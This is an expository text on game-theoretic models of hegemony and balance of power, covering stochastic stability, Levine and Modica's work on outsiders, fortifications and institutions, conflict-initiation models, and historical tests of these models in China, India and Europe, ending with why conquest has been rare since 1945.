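In most of the models so far, an absorbed agent never returns, so hegemony is permanent once it begins. Real empires, however, break up into several states, for example when a revolt succeeds against the odds or a dynasty ends in civil war. Balances of power also end, often because one side has a run of luck. If neither outcome is permanent, the one that is harder to leave will be in place most of the time.

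### Comparing the two exits

Suppose a region can be in only two conditions, hegemony or a balance of power. Several kinds of rare shock, such as a mutiny or a failed harvest, each occur with chance ε in any year. A hegemony breaks up only if three particular shocks coincide, which has a chance of ε³. A balance ends if two coincide, which has a chance of ε². Over a long period, the region must move from hegemony to balance as often as it moves back, so

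share of time in hegemony × ε³ = share of time in balance × ε²

The region therefore spends 1/ε times as long in hegemony as in balance.

| Chance of each shock (ε) | Average length of a hegemony | Average length of a balance | Share of time in hegemony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 years | 25 years | 83% |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 100 years | 91% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 years | 10,000 years | 99% |

As ε falls towards zero, the share approaches 100%, so hegemony is stochastically stable here. If a balance took three shocks to upset and a hegemony only two, the balance would be stochastically stable instead. Economists call the exponent of ε, here 3 or 2, the resistance to leaving a condition.

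The last row also shows a weakness of the method. A region that started in balance would stay there for 10,000 years on average, which is longer than written history. When shocks are that rare, the starting point predicts what we will observe better than stochastic stability does.

Levine and Modica (2017), in *Intervention and Peace*, give two examples of how unpredictable the shocks can be. In 1913, German soldiers in Alsace-Lorraine beat a shoemaker who had laughed at them, and up to 3,000 people protested, but the German Empire kept control of the region. In 1911, a rebel in the Chinese city of Wuhan was injured by a bomb he was making. Soldiers who sympathised with him mutinied to prevent his execution, and within a year the Chinese Empire had fallen, although similar revolts had failed for a decade.

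### Why luck favours hegemony

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, model two societies that compete for land. At most one unit changes hands each period. A society with a large enough military advantage loses land only if its rival is unusually lucky, and the larger the advantage, the more luck the rival needs. In their simplest example, a rival with even one unit of land has an ordinary chance of gaining another. The border then moves back and forth at random until one society has all the land, after which it rarely moves.

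The model also includes outsiders, who live behind a sea or a desert and can disrupt either society at little risk to themselves. Their strength counts equally on both sides of a fight, but it matters much more to rebels, who have almost no strength of their own, than to a hegemon.

Suppose there are ten units of land, each supplies one unit of strength, and ε is 0.1. A revolt has an ordinary chance of success if the combined strength of the hegemon and the outsiders is at most nine times that of the rebels and the outsiders. If the ratio is higher, the resistance equals the ratio minus nine. The table shows how the outsiders' strength affects the result.

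| Strength of outsiders | Ratio of strengths in a revolt | Share of time in hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 11 | 96% |
| 1.1 | 10.1 | 73% |
| 1.25 or more | 9 or less | 18% |

In the last row, all eleven ways of dividing the land are equally common, and two of them are hegemonies. In this model, strong outsiders therefore remove the tendency towards hegemony without creating one towards equality.

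A small difference between the societies can determine which one rules. If one of them gets 20% more strength from each unit of land and the outsiders have a strength of 1, the stronger society holds everything about 99% of the time and the weaker one about 1%. Levine and Modica conclude that conflict selects for institutions that produce the most state power. These institutions tend to set taxes higher than is best for the inhabitants.

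Levine and Modica assume that conflict follows automatically when two powers are next to each other with no barrier between them. Nobody in the model chooses whether to fight, so treaties and deterrence can't prevent conflict. The model explains why luck tends to accumulate on one side once fighting is common, but not how rivals might avoid fighting.

### What outsiders and cannons change

Outsiders do more to preserve a balance if they deliberately help the weaker side. England did this in continental Europe for centuries, protected by the Channel. In the last major battle of the American Revolution, 8,000 French soldiers and a French fleet supported 11,000 Americans against Britain. Levine and Modica warn in a 2017 paper that such help often prolongs a war. If outsiders stay away, the stronger side usually wins fairly quickly and peace follows, but the weaker side loses its independence.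 Strong enough intervention may lead to a tense but lasting peace between the two.

Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, ask what kind of states survive in such a balance. Each society in their model has a commercial elite, which pays taxes, and a military elite, which receives them. In an extractive society, the military elite decides and takes the full amount, set to 1. In an inclusive society, the commercial elite decides and pays only a fraction τ of that amount. Any conqueror's military elite receives the full amount from the conquered society.

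A commercial elite therefore gains nothing from conquering its neighbour but would lose a lot if its neighbour conquered it. Inclusive societies rarely attack, but they defend themselves hard. They are the "weakest" of the title because they conquer others less often, even if their soldiers fight just as well.

Their survival depends on whether fighting hard makes a difference. The strength of a defence is

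w + (1 − w) × effort

where w, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the work fortifications do. If w is 1, the walls are equally strong whoever stands behind them, and the commercial elite's greater determination is wasted. If w is low, that determination counts.

When outsiders are strong, a balance between inclusive societies is stochastically stable only if

(1 − w)² > τ(1 − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

For an inclusive society to last, w must be below about 0.66 if it pays its military elite a tenth of what an extractive society does, and below 0.28 if it pays three-tenths. If it pays more than about 0.38 of what an extractive society does, it doesn't last whatever its fortifications are like, because its commercial elite has too little to defend.

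The model has three possible long-run outcomes:

| Outsiders | Fortifications | What lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong or weak | One extractive hegemon |
| Strong | Strong | A balance between extractive societies |
| Strong | Weak | A balance between inclusive societies |

An inclusive hegemony doesn't last because the conquered commercial elite has strong reason to revolt, while the conquering commercial elite gains nothing by keeping control. So although cannons make attacks easier, in this model they protect the less aggressive kind of state by making city walls less useful.

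### Who starts the fighting?

In most of the models in earlier sections, the outcome depends on the odds of winning. In *Conflict initiation function shapes the evolution of persistent outcomes in group conflict*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Marcos-Prieto (2024) argue that who tends to start conflicts matters more in the long run. They prove that only hegemony lasts if stronger groups are more likely to attack, and only an equal balance lasts if weaker groups are. If strength makes no difference to who attacks, every division of resources keeps appearing.

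Suppose two groups share four units of land. Each side is equally likely to win a fight, and the winner takes one unit. A hegemon, which holds all four units, never attacks because it has nothing to gain, but a group without land can still revolt. The table gives each group's yearly chance of starting a fight under three rules, and the share of time the land is divided in each way.

| | All equally likely to attack | Stronger more likely | Weaker more likely |
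|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no land | 1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Weaker group with 1 unit | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Either of two equal groups | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Stronger group with 3 units | 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| **Time in hegemony** | 57% | 99.7% | 3% |
| **Time at 3 and 1** | 29% | 0.1% | 28% |
| **Time at 2 and 2** | 14% | 0.2% | 70% |

In the last column, the land is evenly divided most of the time because two equal groups rarely fight, while an unequal division soon provokes the weaker side.

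The odds of winning stop affecting the result only when conflict is extremely rare. If, in the last column, the larger group wins nine fights in ten and a landless group's revolt succeeds one time in twenty, the balance holds only 15% of the time and hegemony 55%. If each step towards equality made attacks a thousand times rarer instead of ten times rarer, the balance would again hold most of the time (98%). So the theorem doesn't make decisiveness (γ) irrelevant over a few centuries.

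The result also requires that a group with no resources can win some back. Under the standard contest formula, a side with no resources has no chance of winning, so a hegemony would never end. Bilancini and colleagues think this is too strict, because a conquered population can still revolt.

They find frequent attacks by the weaker side harder to explain than frequent attacks by the stronger side. The weaker side may have less to lose or have a refuge. Afghan fighters could raid from mountains where stronger armies struggled to follow, and England could attack continental powers from behind the Channel. As in the conquest game, a γ below 1 would also give the poorer side more reason to attack. When γ is above 1, a stronger side that follows its incentives will attack more often, and both models predict hegemony.

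### How often has one power dominated?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that when a state grows too strong, others arm, copy its methods and form alliances against it, so no single state stays dominant. He thought this was true in every period of history, but the evidence came almost entirely from modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, tested the idea on eight other cases, including Assyria, ancient China, ancient India, the rise of Rome and the Americas before and after Columbus. These cases usually ended in hegemony. According to Levine and Modica, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), by the same research team, decisively rejects the idea that military competition naturally leads to a balance.

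Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) reports that the book's wider survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years found balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common. Europe was unusual in never falling under one power. Most systems moved towards dominance by one state over time, and in some that dominance lasted for centuries.

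These results are strong evidence against Waltz's general claim, but weaker evidence for absorption. Kaufman and colleagues call a state a hegemon if it effectively controls other states' foreign policy, and they classify a system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Vietnam and Korea kept their own rulers under Ming supremacy, and Rome never conquered the Parthian Empire. Some of the dominance in the survey is closer to the tribute and indirect rule described in the previous section than to one agent owning everything.

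The case studies also point to influences that γ doesn't capture. An empire could grow further if its officials knew how to turn conquered land into taxes and soldiers and it could send orders quickly. Expansion also often brought an empire into contact with new opponents. In modern Europe, Russia and the United States entered the system from outside and helped prevent any state at the centre from dominating, much like the outsiders in Levine and Modica's models.

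### China, India and Europe

In their 2013 paper, Levine and Modica counted the years in which one state ruled a region:

| Region | Period | Share of years under one state |
|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BC – AD 2013 | 72% |
| Egypt | 2686 – 1069 BC | 87% |
| Persia | 550 BC – AD 651 | 84% |

They attribute two exceptions, India and Europe after the fall of Rome, to outsiders. Scandinavia had about 5% of the population of continental western Europe in the year 1000, and England later had about 8%. Central Asia had about 5% of India's population, while Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's.

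The start dates favour hegemony, because each count begins with a great empire. China's starts in 221 BC, when Qin completed its conquests. If it started in 475 BC, to include the wars among the seven states, the share would be 64%.

How individual periods are classified matters just as much. The 2013 paper counts the Song dynasty's years from 960 to 1127 as a hegemony, while the 2022 paper counts them as a balance between the Song and a rival state in the northeast. That change and the earlier starting date together reduce China's share from 72% to 58%. Oxford University Press says that China never returned to a struggle among several states after 221 BC, but Levine and Modica count five breaks in unity, lasting about 630 years in total.

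The 2022 paper divides the history of three regions into 15 periods and classifies each by the strength of outsiders, the strength of fortifications and the outcome. The shares of time below come from the paper's dates for these periods.

| Region | Periods | Hegemonies | Share of time in hegemony |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 200 BC – 1748 | 5 | 1 | 11% |
| China, 202 BC – 1839 | 5 | 3 | 65% |
| Europe, 149 BC – 1607 | 5 | 1 | 27% |

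There was a balance of power in ten of the 15 periods, which cover about 65% of the time, so it is surprising that Levine and Modica say their data reject the view that a balance is normal. The data support the narrower claim that the outcome depends on how strong outsiders are. All four periods with weak outsiders had a hegemony, and ten of the 11 with strong outsiders had a balance. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, which united the country.

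With institutions included, the theory predicts 14 of the 15 outcomes, or 12 if the doubtful cases are counted against it. Guessing a balance between extractive states for every period would be right eight times.

This is a good fit, but not a very demanding test, because the explanation isn't fully independent of the history. Levine and Modica decided who counted as an outsider partly by looking at which neighbours had invaded successfully without suffering an invasion in return. Their explanation of China's unity also changed. In their 2013 paper, they attributed it to the small number of Mongols. In their 2022 paper, they treat outsiders as strong from 221 to 1279, then argue that so many Mongols left to rule the lands they had conquered that Mongolia became too weak to disrupt China.

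The claim about cannons rests on only two cases of balance between inclusive states, Song China and Renaissance Europe. In Europe, institutions started becoming more inclusive before effective siege guns arrived. Levine and Modica reply that cannons only had to make the change last, not start it.

### Terrain as a rival explanation

Europe's mountains and seas could also explain why it stayed divided. Levine and Modica doubt this, because maps don't clearly show that Europe is more divided by geography than China, and because the argument doesn't explain India.

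Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the argument by simulation. They divided the land into small cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbours fight at random, the side with more productive land is more likely to win, and mountains and other obstacles make conquest harder. States that have grown can also break up.

They found that terrain alone was enough to make China unite and Europe stay divided, but it wasn't necessary. Differences in land productivity gave the same result, because northern China has a large core of productive land from which one state can grow strong enough to conquer the rest.

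The simulations show that either cause could have been enough, which makes it harder to tell from the historical record which one was. Outsiders could be a third cause. China, India and Europe are only three regions, and they differ in all these ways at once. Splitting their history into 15 periods adds less information than 15 independent cases would, because the mountains stay the same and one period's institutions shape the next.

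Decisiveness is even harder to test, because researchers can only infer γ from who won these wars. Qin's conquests could reflect a high γ, better administration, or poor cooperation among its victims. Inferring a high γ from Qin's conquests and then using it to explain them would be circular.

### Why has conquest become rare since 1945?

Levine and Modica say their model no longer applies after the sixteenth century, when European states could attack almost everyone else from safe bases at home. These states had little reason to prevent hegemony elsewhere, and in the nineteenth century they fought to preserve the Chinese Empire. So even strong outsiders don't always support a balance of power.

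The period since 1945 fits the hegemony models even less well. Tanisha Fazal, in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), notes that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average. At that rate, about 26 would have disappeared between 1945 and 2024. Some did, including South Vietnam, which North Vietnam defeated in 1975. But no member of the United Nations permanently lost its independence through conquest in those years, since Kuwait, which was conquered, soon regained its independence.

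States still attack each other for land, as Altman's count of attempted conquests shows, but they mostly aim at small areas. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a much larger attempt. After failing to take Kyiv, Russia declared four Ukrainian regions annexed, a partial absorption on a scale that had become very unusual.

Several explanations could account for the change:

- **Nuclear weapons** make an attack on a nuclear state or its close allies extremely dangerous. This may explain why the great powers haven't fought a major war with each other, but most small states have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and they have survived too.
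- **Norms** against conquest make it harder for a conqueror to gain recognition. Kaufman and colleagues cite Robert Jackson's argument that the principle of national self-determination helped to break up the European colonial empires. Popular attachment to a nation also makes conquered people more likely to revolt.
- **Trade** can make conquest less worthwhile, but it was also extensive before 1914, when the great powers were still taking colonies.
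- **Territory may be worth less** to a conqueror if wealth depends more on skills and investment than on farmland. Researchers disagree about this. Some argue that modern conquests cost more than they yield, while Peter Liberman argues that conquerors can still profit from industrial economies.

Nuclear weapons, the United Nations and American military dominance all date from the 1940s, and there is only one world to observe, so we can't use timing to separate their effects. Eighty years is also a short period to judge from. If a war that set off a new wave of conquest had a 1% chance of starting each year, there would still be a 45% chance of seeing no such war in that time.

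Levine and Modica's models suggest that conquest may also be rare because the United States intervenes to prevent it. Levine and Modica note that the United States, protected by oceans, has about the same population relative to Eurasia as England had relative to continental Europe. They hope it will likewise prevent any single power from dominating Eurasia, which they divide into Europe, Russia, China, India and the Islamic countries. If American intervention is the main reason conquest is rare, conquest should become more common when the United States withdraws. If the main reason is that territory has become less valuable, a withdrawal should make little difference.
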